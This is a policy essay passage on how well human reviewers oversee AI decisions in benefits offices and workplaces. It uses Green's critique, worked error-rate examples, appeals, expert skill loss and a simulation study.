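Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that most of these policies rely on people to do something that research suggests they do badly. People tend to defer to an algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Telling them to use their judgment or explaining the algorithm's output doesn't reliably help.

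Green argues that such rules can do harm even if the reviewer decides no worse than the algorithm. A government agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial system can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. This reassures the public and lets the agency adopt a system it might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame. The officials who bought the system and the company that built it may escape responsibility, although they had far more power to prevent the error.

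Suppose the benefits office's AI errs on 30% of hard files, so the law allows the office to use it on them only if a person reviews each answer. If reviewers catch half of the errors, 15% of those decisions will still be wrong, whereas the expert alone would have erred on 4%. Review reduces the AI's errors, but the rule leads to worse decisions than a ban on using the AI for hard files, because under a ban the office would have sent those files to the expert.

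Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the evidence, and a body accountable to voters would have to approve the plan.

The evidence on reviewers supports his first point. Reviewers may make less effort as the AI improves, and people working with AI have on average done worse than whichever of the two performs better alone. The claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems is harder to test, because it depends on what an agency would have done without the rule. If it would have used the same AI with no review, even a mediocre reviewer is an improvement.

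Green's critique applies most strongly to rules that require a person to be present without specifying what that person must do. SB 947 goes further by requiring an employer to drop any output that the reviewer can't corroborate. The AI Act requires that the overseer be able to override the system. But neither requires the organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, which is the evidence Green would want to see first.

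### What error counts leave out

A family that loses its benefits may want a person to answer for the decision, even if the AI errs less often than a person would. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects the EU rule with human dignity and the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. A lower error rate won't change the minds of people who hold this view. But meeting their objection requires a reviewer with real authority over the case, and one who has 30 seconds per file can do little more for the family than add a name to the decision.

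Accountability can also reduce errors over time if the person who answers for a decision can change how the office works. A manager who has to explain a series of wrongful refusals can replace the AI or move more files to experts, but a reviewer usually can't do either.

Giving applicants the right to contest a decision may be the cheapest way to use a person's time, because the applicants help to find the errors. Suppose that 12 of the 24 errors the best plan leaves are wrongful refusals, and that four of those 12 families appeal, along with 16 families whom the office rightly refused. A second expert, who errs on 4% of cases, decides all 20 from scratch for $200. On average she corrects 3.8 errors and makes 0.6 new ones, so the appeals remove 3.2 errors at about $62 each, whereas preventing one more error by any other means would cost the office $500.

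The office could cover these appeals by moving 40 medium files from the expert to a reviewer, which would add only 0.4 errors. However, appeals don't correct wrongful payments, and they don't help the eight wrongly refused families who didn't appeal, perhaps because they didn't understand the letter or couldn't face more paperwork.

Contesting a decision also requires information. The SCHUFA ruling matters here because an applicant who doesn't know what went into her score can't say which part is wrong. SB 947 entitles workers to a description of their own data that the system used, but only if the employer relied primarily on the system.

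### Keeping experts in practice

An expert who no longer decides cases may be unable to do so when the AI fails, as Bainbridge warned in the 1980s. This is a reason to keep sending her some cases even when the AI would handle them slightly better.

In an invented example, the AI's error rates have fallen to a quarter of today's level, so the office no longer needs expert decisions. If the AI breaks down, experts can decide 300 urgent files a day. They get 4% wrong if they are in practice and 8% wrong if they aren't, so lost skill causes 12 more errors a day.

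| Daily practice | Added errors per year of 250 days | Breakdown days needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard files | About 47 | About 4 |
| 150 hard files | About 141 | About 12 |
| 150 hard and 50 medium files | 500 | About 42 |

The added errors come partly from the expert's mistakes and partly from reviews that no longer fit the budget. Practice on hard files adds few errors because she is nearly as accurate on them as a reviewer with the AI's help. The last 50 files account for most of the added errors in the bottom row because they include medium files, on which review is much more accurate than she is. A small requirement aimed at the right cases could therefore be worthwhile where a 20% minimum would not be. The example assumes that 50 files a day are enough to keep her error rate at 4%, which an office would have to test.

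*HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of trade-off for software engineering and manufacturing. The system first applies the organisation's rules, such as a ban on fully automating safety-critical work. A learning algorithm then chooses among the remaining options, which range from a person working alone to AI working alone. The simulation tracks workers' fatigue, trust and loss of skill as well as the quality of the work.

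Stricter rules moved work from full automation to supervised AI, and in manufacturing they sometimes improved performance and reduced fatigue at the same time. A constraint can't improve the best possible plan, but the algorithm doesn't start with that plan. It learns from the results of one subtask at a time and doesn't account for the long-run effects on workers, so a sensible rule can keep it from making serious mistakes. No level of strictness was best in every setting.

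Pelechano and colleagues had to assume how quickly people tire and lose skills, so their results can help an organisation compare rules but can't establish how much practice a real expert needs. An organisation could find out by giving groups of experts different numbers of files to decide without the AI, then testing all of them on the same set of files every few months.
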